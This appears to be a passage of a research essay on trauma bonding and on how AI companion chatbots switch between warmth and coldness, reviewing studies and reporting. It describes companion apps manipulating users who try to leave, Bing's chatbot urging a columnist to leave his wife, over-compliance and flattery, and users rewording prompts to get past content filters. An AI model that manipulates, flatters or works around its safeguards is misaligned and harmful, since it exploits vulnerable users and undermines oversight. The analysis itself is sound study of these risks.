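Many women stay with violent men because leaving is dangerous or expensive. The sociologist Richard Gelles found that women were more likely to stay if they were unemployed and hadn't finished high school. Other researchers have found that resources matter less. In a study by Rounsaville, the women who left didn't tend to have better-paid jobs or fewer dependants than those who stayed. They were more likely to have been severely abused, to fear being killed, or to have learned that the man was also abusing the children.

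Gelles also found that women were more likely to stay when the violence was less severe and less frequent, whereas Dutton and Painter found that more abuse went with more attachment. Both findings can be true, because severe violence could drive a woman out of the house and leave her more attached to the man she has left. One of Henderson's interviewees wanted badly to leave her husband, but added, "I don't want to want to leave". Staying is therefore a poor measure of love, for much the same reason that continued lever-pressing is.

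Another possibility is that people who have put years into a relationship commit themselves further to justify the time they have already put in, which psychologists call entrapment. A review by Strube found that women were more likely to stay if they were married, had been in the relationship for longer and felt more committed to it. Entrapment can happen even if the man was never kind, as long as he once seemed worth the investment.

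Money can affect feelings as well as decisions. In Henderson's data, women who had considered returning for financial reasons scored somewhat higher on emotional involvement (a correlation of 0.21). But women with higher incomes were more likely to say that they still loved their partners and wanted to get back together, even though they had made fewer attempts to do so. Henderson calls this result inconsistent with her others, and it may be due to chance, since she ran 116 tests on a small sample.

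The most developed rival explanation is that some people already have a vulnerable attachment style when they enter the relationship. Henderson rated the women on four attachment patterns, which combine a positive or negative view of oneself with a positive or negative view of others. Preoccupied people think badly of themselves and well of others, so they crave closeness and worry about losing it. Fearful people think badly of both and tend to withdraw. About 87% of the women best fitted one of these two patterns, whereas about 50–60% of people in non-clinical samples are secure.

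After controlling for the amount of abuse, Henderson found that preoccupied women were more likely to say they still loved their partners and wanted them back. The correlation was 0.42, more than twice that between intermittency and expecting a reconciliation. Fearful women tended to feel more distant from their partners and had less social contact with them.

But Henderson based her ratings on interviews with the women after they had left. Years of abuse could make a secure person preoccupied, and she thought past and current relationships probably both contribute. Measuring attachment style before a relationship began could settle this, but researchers would have to recruit many people and wait for some of them to enter relationships with violent partners.

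Fear might also produce the feeling of love more directly. Reid and colleagues describe a theory from Dee Graham and her colleagues that victims misread terror as love. Both involve a racing heart and an inability to think about anyone else. If the theory is right, kindness matters mainly because it makes the mistake believable, and a little kindness might be enough, whether or not it came regularly.

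### Definitions and blame

Researchers disagree about what they are trying to explain. *Trauma Bonding and Interpersonal Crimes* (Reid, 2024) lists overlapping labels, including Stockholm syndrome, hostage captor effect and trauma-coerced attachment. Some accounts of Dutton and Painter's theory give two conditions for a trauma bond, while others add captivity. Reid and colleagues list four factors that could lead to a trauma bond: a perceived threat to survival, perceived kindness, isolation and an inability to escape.

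Some definitions of traumatic bonding include its supposed cause. Reyes defines it as a bond in which one person intermittently victimises the other. Under that definition, every traumatic bond involves intermittent abuse, so finding such abuse in these bonds is not evidence that intermittency produces them. Researchers need to measure attachment separately from the treatment that supposedly caused it, as Dutton and Painter tried to do.

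The best-known questionnaire, the Stockholm Syndrome Scale, measures more than attachment. Graham and colleagues developed it with 764 undergraduate women, and its 49 items cover distorted thinking as a way of coping, psychological damage such as depression, and the belief that one's survival depends on a partner's love. Someone could score highly because abuse has made her depressed, without being especially attached. George (2015), in *Traumatic Bonding and Intimate Partner Violence*, confirmed the three components in a survey of 508 adults and found that they were linked to violence in the relationship. George suggests that insecure attachment may alter these links, but did not compare inconsistent partners with consistent ones.

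No one seems to know how common traumatic bonding is, either. Reid and colleagues found no clear evidence on the percentage of victims who develop it, and eleven years later Reid wrote that little was still known about how it forms or persists. Research on the bonds of sex trafficking victims was also so scarce that Casassa, Ploss and Karandikar (2024), in *He Loves Me Hard and Then He Abuses Me Hard*, interviewed people who work with survivors.

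Critics also worry that the concept shifts blame from abusers to victims. Reid warns that some labels suggest the victim is colluding in the crime. Older theories were more explicit, describing women as masochistic, helpless or codependent. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe (2025), in *The Invisible Abuser*, compare this to investigating traffic accidents on the assumption that the pedestrian is always at fault. They argue that abusers create the attachment deliberately, by winning a woman's trust and then alternating affection with cruelty.

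### Attachment without captivity

Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's study excludes several other explanations for why women stay with abusive men. Lesiak interviewed 18 British women for two to three hours each. All had suffered repeated abuse, supported themselves financially and said they had stayed only because of their feelings for the man. Many had lived apart from their partners. Lesiak screened out anyone who had stayed because of threats, money, family pressure, addiction or mental illness.

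The women described partners with two sides, one charming and devoted, the other cruel. One, Amelia, said she could list 100 happy things from the abusive relationship, but nothing stood out as really happy in her 12-year marriage to a man who didn't abuse her. Many compared their feelings to addiction, and three had moved to another city to avoid contact. In the University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build ‘trauma bonds’ with victims* (2025), Lesiak says the relationships work like a slot machine, "with unpredictable wins, sudden losses, and escalating self-blame".

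If these accounts are accurate, a woman can be intensely attached to an abuser without being his captive or depending on him for money, which is a problem for versions of the theory that require captivity. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe also argue that captivity and unequal power are too common to explain the bond. They cite an FBI analysis of more than 1,200 hostage and barricade cases, only an estimated 8% of which showed any sign of Stockholm syndrome.

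But they also conclude that intermittent reinforcement alone can produce a powerful bond, which eighteen interviews can't establish. Lesiak recruited only women who were both abused and attached, so the study can't show how often people receive the same treatment and stop caring. Suppose that 1,000 women have partners who alternate between kindness and cruelty, that 50 become strongly attached, and that a researcher interviews 18 of those 50. All 18 would describe a partner who was both kind and cruel, even if strong attachment were twice as common among women with steady partners.

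Other things the women had in common could also explain their attachment. All 18 reported childhood adversity, as a theory based on prior attachment style would predict. Most had also been left by their partners and wanted them back, and people often pine for someone who has left them, even if that person was never cruel. Lesiak didn't interview the men, so the claim that they acted deliberately rests on the women's descriptions.

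### Inconsistent parents and anxious attachment

Milder inconsistency is far more common than abuse, and attachment researchers have long suspected that it affects how children attach to their parents. In the usual account, children whose parents respond inconsistently become anxious, so they cling, protest and are hard to soothe, while children whose parents consistently reject them become avoidant. Clinging would make sense if it sometimes got the parent to respond, just as it makes sense to keep pressing a lever that sometimes delivers food.

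The original evidence that inconsistent care makes children anxiously attached was thin. Mary Ainsworth and her colleagues observed 23 babies at home in Baltimore during their first year and then watched how they reacted to brief separations. Only four fell into the anxious group. Much larger studies followed, but they mostly measured how sensitive parents were overall. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn combined many of them in their 1997 meta-analysis, *Sensitivity and Attachment*, and found a correlation of 0.24 between a mother's sensitivity and her child's security. The link is reliable but modest, accounting for about 6% of the variance. Because it concerns the average level of care, it doesn't show that inconsistent care makes children more anxious than equally insensitive but predictable care.

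People with a preoccupied attachment style are thought to have had inconsistent parents, so Henderson expected them to have had more intermittent partners as well. A small test in adults in her thesis found that they had not.

An anxiously attached child shows a lot of proximity-seeking and separation distress, but gets less from the parent as a safe haven and secure base. If inconsistency makes a child anxiously attached, it strengthens two of the four markers of attachment and weakens the other two. Someone who counted only how often the child sought the parent out would conclude that inconsistency had strengthened the bond.

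### Changing and uncertain affection

Social psychologists can randomly assign people to different patterns of approval, which abuse researchers can't do. In *Gain and Loss of Esteem as Determinants of Interpersonal Attractiveness* (1965), Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder arranged for 80 female students to overhear another woman, who was working for the experimenters, give her opinion of them on seven occasions. Each student then rated how much she liked the woman, from −10 to +10.

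| What the student overheard | Average liking |
| --- | --- |
| Criticism, then praise | 7.67 |
| Praise throughout | 6.42 |
| Criticism throughout | 2.52 |
| Praise, then criticism | 0.87 |

The students liked the woman whose criticism turned to praise more than the one who had praised them all along, even though she had praised them less in total. Aronson and Linder suggested that earlier criticism makes later praise feel more earned, and that the praise relieves the hurt the criticism caused. The second explanation resembles Dutton and Painter's idea about relief.

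The first and last rows are the most relevant comparison for inconsistency. Those two groups heard about the same mixture of praise and criticism, yet their liking differed by almost seven points. A change in approval can clearly affect liking apart from the average level of approval. But the effect depended on the direction of the change, and a partner who keeps alternating between warmth and hostility changes in both directions. The experiment had one change in each condition, so it can't show whether gains in liking would outweigh losses over many changes. The result has also been hard to reproduce. Tognoli and Keisner tried in 1972 and did not find the advantage for criticism followed by praise.

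Erin Whitchurch, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert tested uncertainty more directly in *"He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not . . ."* (2011). They told 47 female students that men at other universities had looked at their Facebook profiles. Some women were told that the men they were about to see had liked them best, some that these men had liked them an average amount, and the rest that it could be either. The uncertain women were the most attracted to the men. They also reported thinking about the men more, which the researchers suggested might explain the attraction.

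On average, the uncertain women had less reason to feel liked than the women in the first group, so the uncertainty itself seems to have increased their attraction. This is the best evidence here that not knowing whether someone likes you can make them more attractive. But it comes from one small experiment in which the women had never met the men, the uncertainty lasted minutes, and none of the men was ever unkind.

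Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Are You Into Me?*, for example, Gurit Birnbaum and colleagues (2018) found that people were more sexually attracted to a prospective partner when they felt certain of that person's interest. The researchers suggest that holding back desire protects people from rejection. The results may differ because the women in the Facebook experiment had less at stake, with no prospect of an awkward meeting.

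*When Does Playing Hard to Get Increase Romantic Attraction?* (Xianchi Dai, Ping Dong and Jayson Jia, 2014) describes a speed-dating experiment in which a woman acted either responsive or cool towards male students. When she was cool, men who had already committed themselves to pursuing her liked her less but had a stronger desire to see her again.

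## How chatbots come to be warm at one moment and cold at the next

Chatbots can switch between warmth and coldness for different reasons. A company may write a jealous character, or a user may ask for one. A companion's tone can also change because an update replaced the model behind it, a filter blocked a reply, or the software dropped part of the conversation. The cause matters because a jealous character turns hostile in response to something the user did, whereas an update affects all users at once, regardless of what they did.

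### A jealous girlfriend written by a company

Ani is the clearest example of a company writing hostility into a companion. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to its chatbot, Grok, and one of the first was Ani, an anime-style young woman. On launch day an X user posted what they claimed were the character's instructions, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*.

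*xAI Ani System Prompt*, a copy of the prompt posted on a personal blog, describes the chatbot character Ani as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a committed, codependent relationship. Ani's love is "deep and warm", but the character is also possessive and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", expects the user's undivided adoration, and is meant to shout expletives when jealous.

The text is probably genuine. 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots* includes a passage in which Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer quoted the lines about jealousy and codependence, including their spelling mistakes. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's own website exposed the instructions for several personas, including Ani. But the full copy isn't official, and xAI may have changed the instructions since.

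If Ani follows these instructions, most replies should be close to +5 on the warmth scale, with sharp drops when the user is rude or gives cause for jealousy. The hostility therefore depends on what the user does, and no instruction is to withhold affection at random. The word "unpredictable" appears only among tips on sounding natural, such as keeping some replies short.

The instructions could still produce unpredictable behaviour because they contradict each other. In one line Ani has only just met the user, and in another they are a committed couple. One line calls for cold, distant replies to rudeness, and another calls for shouted expletives. A language model could follow either, so the same rude remark might get "Damn, okay" one evening and a tirade the next. The instructions also don't define what should make Ani jealous, so a user who mentions dinner with friends might get friendly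 questions or an outburst.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok's companions between November 2025 and January 2026. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the companions were possessive, compared themselves with the user's real friends, and presented themselves as more understanding and trustworthy than real people. The assessment doesn't report how often this happened, or that the companions ever withdrew their affection. When a tester asked one to talk all night, it agreed immediately. So there is good evidence that the companions were possessive, but much less that they were volatile.

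Another of xAI's characters, a red panda called Bad Rudi, insults the user and suggests they commit crimes together. A character that insults everyone all the time is hostile but not volatile, and people who select it presumably want the insults.

### Ani's affection levels

Ani also comes with game-like rewards. Common Sense Media found that users raise their relationship level by spending time talking to a companion and doing things it "likes", and unlock clothing for it by maintaining streaks. The details of the scoring are much less certain. In its coverage of the launch, Euronews (2025) described an "affection system" in which the user's choices affect whether Ani blushes or sends a heart, but this description came from Grok itself, and a chatbot can easily invent plausible features of the product it belongs to.

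The most specific numbers come from the software company CyberLink's blog post *Complete Guide to Ani*, which gives a range of −10 to +15 for the affection score. A basic greeting supposedly adds 1 point and a sweet compliment adds 5 to 10, while a rude tone subtracts 3 to 8. If the range refers to a running total, two or three compliments would take a new user from zero to the top. That seems too easy for a system meant to keep people coming back, so I would treat these numbers as guesses.

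The leaked instructions don't mention a score, but they contain slots for the time of day, Ani's clothing and the background music. Other software presumably fills these in, and it could supply a relationship level in the same way. The blog's English text calls for Ani to answer in a happy, curious voice, but the Chinese version below it calls for a soft, relaxed one. Perhaps the software changes this line as the relationship develops, though the blog doesn't explain the difference.

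Reports also differ on what the levels unlock. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* states that Ani becomes sexually explicit after a certain level of engagement, and 9to5Mac says this happens "after a while". But the instruction to be explicit in the leaked text has no such condition.

If Ani's scoring works roughly as CyberLink describes, its rewards are predictable, closer to those of a loyalty card than a slot machine. Users know that compliments earn points, and a single good compliment can make up for a rude remark. They also have another reason to return every day, because missing a day breaks their streak. Even if Ani's users proved unusually persistent, it would be hard to tell whether the jealousy, the points, the streaks or the steady flow of affection was responsible.

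### Cold and cruel characters written by users

On Character.AI, users write most of the hostile characters. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) examines 2.1 million English greetings collected between July 2024 and January 2025. A greeting is a character's opening message, and it also guides how the model plays the character. One of the most popular characters in the sample, Alice the Bully, had 259 million chats and opens with "Get out of my way, you dweeb." Another in the top ten is a psychologist who asks what brings the user in.

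Relationship drama with boyfriends and husbands was one of the most popular themes. The men ranged from supportive to jealous to abusive. Some were clingy, while others were so distant that the user had to win their love. Two graduate students who didn't know the purpose of the study each rated 300 greetings, and judged the user to be less powerful than the other characters in 43% of cases and more powerful in 17%.

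*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 1,468 of the site's most popular characters with those of 1,000 chosen at random.

| What the creator wrote | Popular characters | Random sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
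| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

Obsession and violence were about twice as common among the popular characters. This fits the idea that users are drawn to these traits, but a character may also be popular because it comes from a famous anime series. The violence figure overstates how many characters mistreat the user, because it includes characters who are violent only towards other people. About 8% of the popular characters belonged to the mafia or another criminal gang.

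The more basic problem is that both studies examined what creators wrote, not what the chatbots then did. A character whose description calls him cruel may turn sweet after two messages. Kieserman and colleagues quote a Reddit user who complained of something similar: "All I did was give a single compliment and then she immediately proposed."

Many of these stories also differ from traumatic bonding, which requires the cruelty to come back. One creator described a character as "abusive and doesn't love you", then had the user find a way to make him fall in love. That is a single change from hostility to warmth, like the change from criticism to praise in Aronson and Linder's experiment. Neither study can show how many characters become cruel again once the user has won them over.

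Users may also experience cruelty differently when they have chosen it as part of a story. In NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, Kieserman says the site's chatbots are more like fan fiction than a replacement for companionship. Some users deliberately make their companions less agreeable. One reported teaching the model that real relationships "aren't always just happy and lovey". These users may see a cold reply as good acting, although they can still get more attached to a character than they meant to.

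Both samples have gaps. Lee and Joseph started with creators featured on the homepage and followed their connections to other users, so they may have collected too many popular characters. They sorted greetings into themes by computer, and human readers agreed with the sorting 69% of the time, so the themes are better for comparisons than for exact percentages. Kieserman and colleagues started from a list on the site that left out some popular characters, including impersonations of Elon Musk. Neither study covers characters that users kept private.

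Character.AI also banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after both teams had collected their data. More than half of the site's users were 24 or younger, and a fifth of the popular characters in the NYU study had a school setting, so the characters that people use there now could be quite different.

### Updates and withdrawn models

In February 2023 Replika's developer, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app. Companions that had been sexually affectionate for months suddenly turned their users down. After an outcry, the company restored the old behaviour in March for people who had joined before February. These users went from warmth to rejection and back over several weeks, and nothing they wrote to their companions could have brought the warmth back sooner.

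ChatGPT users had a similar experience with GPT-4o, a model that many of them found unusually warm. In April 2025 an update made it so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users complained that the new model was colder, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

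Users regularly complain about smaller changes. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) analyzed 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people disclosed a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI companion. The largest group, 31% of posts, was about technical issues, including updates that left companions less romantic or with a different personality. Another 26% were about the platforms' rules and moderation. One user complained that a new update "won't let me do ANY romance like it used to".

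People's grief after such changes is good evidence that they were attached, but not that inconsistency caused the attachment. They had usually formed the bond while the companion was reliably warm. The update then made the companion both less warm on average and less consistent, so these cases can't replace the missing experiment.

An update that makes a companion permanently colder is more like extinction than intermittent reinforcement, because the rewards stop and sending more messages won't bring them back. Replika and GPT-4o were restored after users complained to the companies, so the restorations rewarded complaining, if anything.

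### Filters, refusals and lost memory

Filters can interrupt affection much more often than updates do. A filter is software that checks a chatbot's replies and blocks those that break the company's rules. The language model may be playing a devoted lover while the filter screens its replies for sexual or violent wording, so the user gets both tenderness and rejection. Kieserman and colleagues found complaints that Character.AI's filter cut replies off partway through, sometimes at the climax of a scene. One user said it had begun to block even cuddling and kissing.

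Users can find it hard to work out what the filter allows. Chang and colleagues quote a post from someone who had sex with an AI companion one month and "could not even kiss her neck" the next. Users can often get a blocked reply through by rewording their message, and they trade tips on how to do it. If each attempt has a 1-in-3 chance of success, the user will need three attempts on average, sometimes one and sometimes eight, and each attempt brings the next success closer. This is a variable-ratio schedule, the kind that produced the fastest steady responding in pigeons.

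Unpredictable filtering may be the closest thing in companion chatbots to the intermittent rewards of a slot machine, and it could arise without anyone designing it. But it would reward people for getting past the filter, and many of them might blame the company for the interruptions and feel no differently about the companion. Kieserman and colleagues found users who said that heavier filtering had made the characters boring, including one who lost interest after a few messages and went to other apps.

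The model can also refuse without a filter. In *I fell for an AI*, Randall Smith describes a companion that flirted with him until it suddenly decided he had crossed a line. A refusal like this can feel more personal than a blocked message because it comes in the companion's own voice.

Lost memory causes a subtler kind of coldness. A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations unless the software includes them, or a summary, in the text it gives the model. Once the conversations run to hundreds of thousands of words, much of that material may no longer fit. Users in Chang and colleagues' sample complained that companions forgot their names, their "wedding" dates or intimate things they had told them. Some companions changed gender or invented a new past.

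If Theo cheerfully asked Dana's name after two months, the reply might score +2 on the warmth scale and still hurt. But forgetfulness doesn't necessarily weaken the bond. One Replika user called his companion repetitive and "sometimes spacey", yet said in the same post that he loved her and thought of her as his wife.

### Drift in long conversations

A chatbot's character can also shift during a single conversation. A well-known example is from February 2023, when Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In a conversation of about two hours, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It insulted or threatened some other testers. Microsoft blamed very long sessions, among other things, and limited conversations to five turns, a cap it later relaxed. Bing was a search tool, so chatbots can evidently express both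 love and hostility even when nobody has asked for either.

Long conversations cause trouble partly because the model's own replies become part of the text it continues. If the last ten replies were sulky, the next will most likely be sulky too, just as a quarrel in a novel usually lasts for more than a line. The persona's instructions also become a smaller share of the text. Instructions of 500 words make up half of it after 500 words of conversation, but less than 5% after 10,000.

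Drift should therefore produce moods that last for many messages rather than changing at random with each one. A user might sit through a long cold spell or escape it by starting a new conversation. Sending more messages would help much less than it does against a filter, and angry messages could even prolong the quarrel.

More recent products have the problem too. Common Sense Media found that in long conversations, Good Rudi, the Grok companion meant for teenagers, began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and produce sexual content. This serious safeguard failure shows that a chatbot can lose its persona during prolonged use, but the assessment doesn't describe Good Rudi becoming cold.

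### How common volatility is

Most evidence from actual conversations suggests that companion chatbots are usually agreeable. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 30,000 conversations that people had shared as screenshots on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, using software to score the emotions in each message. On average, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism, and less anger and disgust, than the users did.

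The chatbots also tended to match the user's mood. When a user's joy score was 1 point higher, the chatbot's next reply scored about 0.33 points higher for joy. For anger the increase was only 0.11. Companions can copy a person's style too: Replika bots tend to pick up their users' slang, humour and even typos, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*

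If a companion chatbot mirrors its user, someone who is affectionate on Monday and furious on Tuesday may get much the same back. In one of the screenshots, a user swore at a chatbot and it replied by screaming in rage. This kind of swing is fairly predictable because the user has an obvious way to restore the warmth, which is to be nice.

Chu and colleagues estimate that the chatbots played along with about 60–70% of users' extreme sexual and violent messages and about 45% of their harassing ones, and refused or deflected fewer than 10% of each. These figures are rough, because the AI model that sorted the replies agreed with human judges only 61% of the time. Even so, excessive compliance seems to have been a more common fault than coldness.

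Hostile replies were not especially rare, however. Chu and colleagues recorded when each side's messages first crossed a threshold for harassment. In the first four turns, this happened 2,339 times for chatbots and 1,947 times for users. Users led on the first turn, by 827 to 679, and chatbots led on each of the next three. The chatbots' total is equivalent to a little under 8% of the conversations. Some of that harassment was probably role-play that the user wanted, and people are more likely to share a screenshot when a chatbot has done something outrageous.

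These conversations are also too short to show much about volatility. The median excerpt had five turns, and the chatbots wrote about three per conversation on average. Three replies is the minimum needed to see a companion go from warm to cold and back. Companions that are friendly on average can also have large swings in warmth, and Chu and colleagues didn't measure how much a particular companion's warmth varied from day to day.

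About 20% of the Reddit posts in Chang and colleagues' sample concerned risky or unwanted behaviour by companion chatbots. Users reported unexpected guilt, anxiety and attempts to shame them. They also described companions that seemed detached or became intensely needy after a short absence. One user asked why a character had suddenly become sexually coercive, and wondered whether listing "possessive" among its traits had caused this.

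But the 20% is a share of posts, not users. It also includes posts about nonsensical answers, unwanted sexual advances and worries that the chatbot was conscious, so posts about swings in warmth must be a smaller share. The researchers' search terms included "jealous", "fighting" and "ignored me", which may have inflated the number of posts about conflict. Five forums, all devoted to Replika or Character.AI, supplied 94% of the sample.

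We can't calculate a rate from the 665 complaints posted in this category because nobody knows what share of affected users post about it. If one in ten posted, the complaints would represent about 6,650 people, and if one in 10,000 did, about 6.7 million. Researchers have also recorded how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, but this covers only one moment in a conversation.

No published study seems to have followed a random sample of companion chatbot users and measured how warm each reply was over weeks or months. We don't know what share of users experience repeated swings, how large the swings are, or how often they depend on something the user did. I would guess that most users get steady warmth and that large swings are concentrated among people who choose difficult characters, push against filters or have very long conversations. Even if every reply had the same small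 chance of being cold, the people who spend the most time with a companion would see the most cold replies, so finding that they are more attached would be weak evidence that the coldness contributed.

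## What experiments on chatbot users show

Random assignment deals with the problem that the heaviest users see the most cold replies. Randomly assigned groups should start out about equally lonely and keen on chatbots, so a later difference in attachment probably comes from the chatbot. Randomized trials have varied how warm a chatbot is, whether people use one at all, and how it replies when they leave. No published trial seems to have varied only how consistent its warmth is.

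### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports the most informative trial. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and varied how strongly it sought a relationship with them. The versions ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that joked, professed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user.

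The researchers used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the model was. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Using thousands of contrasting replies, the researchers found a pattern of numbers that makes the model more relationship-seeking when software adds it to those lists and less so when it is subtracted. Multiplying the pattern by a larger or smaller number changes the strength of the effect. Each participant got one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people on each, and kept it for the whole month. Written instructions would have been easier to use, but users could have overridden them more easily. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter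 of a point.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. Over the month, they rated the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth, because people came to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging.

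Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Every Friday, participants rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. They were 6 points sadder with the relationship-seeking versions. Sadness also rose by about 2 points a week across all the settings, and slightly faster at the warmer ones, even as people felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern researchers also see in addiction. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a bond that deepened throughout the month.

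Besides collecting ratings, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. Those who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (66 points against 36). Goodbyes were most common at the moderately warm setting, but they were also fairly common at the coldest one, where 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2–4% at the other settings.

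Another 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot and answered questions again a month later. One session with a relationship-seeking version had no detectable effect on how likely they were to seek AI companionship. A month of sessions raised that likelihood by about 6 points. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of sessions as after one. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, so the goodbye comparison is weaker evidence than the comparisons between settings.

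Attachment peaked at 0.5. Participants seem to have found the most effusive version, at 1, off-putting, a reaction Kirk and colleagues compare to the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 is at about 0.3, not far below the peak.

In 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while separation distress rose. The team treats this as a sign of dependence and calculates that one extra person shows it for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discusses personal matters. The classification is less clinical than these figures suggest because it counts only the direction of each trend, so someone whose distress rose slightly and whose liking fell slightly would qualify. The warmer settings had no detectable effect on loneliness,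 depression or general wellbeing.

None of this tests intermittent warmth, because no participant's chatbot switched between affection and coldness. It does show that people can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less even when its warmth is constant, so the same pattern in users of a volatile companion would not be enough to show that the volatility caused it. The coldest setting was also formal rather than hostile. Turning up the dial also raised the model's score on a test of flattery and excessive agreement, from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range than participants experienced, so some of the attachment could be a response to flattery.

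### Chatbots against word games

Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots are more habit-forming than other pastimes. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of the word-game players, 40 had continued after the study and 26 were still playing. Of the Replika users, 14 had continued and six were still chatting.

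This result is decent evidence against the idea that companion chatbots hook most people who try them. It is weaker evidence about typical Replika users, who download the app because they want a companion, whereas the participants were doing a paid task. Wordle, one of the games, offers one new puzzle every day, which is a predictable reward, so people evidently don't need erratic rewards to keep coming back to an app. The researchers asked only about continued use, so the result doesn't show that anyone was more attached to Wordle than to Replika.

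Other trials have had mixed results on whether attachment grows. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study in which 118 people talked to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks and felt less drawn to it over time. They also describe a five-week trial with 149 people, in which those who had emotional conversations with a chatbot every day became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. Mitsuku was older and much less fluent, which may explain the difference.

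In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the topic (personal, impersonal or open-ended) and the medium (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice). People who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, though these associations were small. Participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, so dependence could have led to longer conversations rather than the reverse. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether ChatGPT was responsible.

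A second paper from the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), asked participants whether they would turn to an AI or a human in various situations. The conversations shifted these preferences even when participants hadn't chosen to have those conversations. A trial of intermittent warmth would therefore need to measure preferences at the start, because a month of chatting may change them.

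*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial in which 625 people gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days were less lonely and more sociable afterward than those who stopped for one. The trial included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, so it excluded anyone too attached to their chatbot to accept that price, the group most relevant to questions about attachment.

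### When the user says goodbye

Experiments on single messages get closer to the behaviour of moody companions because they can use real replies from commercial apps. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users say they are leaving. In three collections of chatbot conversations, 12–23% of conversations contained a goodbye, as did more than half of the longest ones.

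The team then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of these conversations, and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although the paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells". Each conversation had four exchanges before the goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

Researchers classed 374 of 1,000 replies to users who were leaving, or 37.4%, as manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Another 200 replies came from Flourish, a wellness app that never tried to stop users from leaving, and including them lowers the overall rate to 31%. The most common type of manipulation, with 128 replies, was complaining that the user was leaving too soon. A further 79 replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 50 described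 holding the user back or refusing to let them go.

De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated" (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025). *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary for an April webinar, still puts the share at over a third.

The researchers started a new conversation or account each time, so the audit doesn't show how one companion responds to the same person over time. If Replika's 31% applied to every goodbye, someone who signed off once a day would get a manipulative reply about twice a week, on an unpredictable schedule, but the replies would be needy rather than affectionate. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also picked popular characters at random, and some of the possessive replies may have come from characters whose creators wanted them to be possessive.

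In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot in a purpose-built app. Each participant then had to send a goodbye, and the app answered with one of six replies chosen at random. After that, they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

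| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written | Intent to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 | 45.6 |
| Withheld information: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 | 43.0 |
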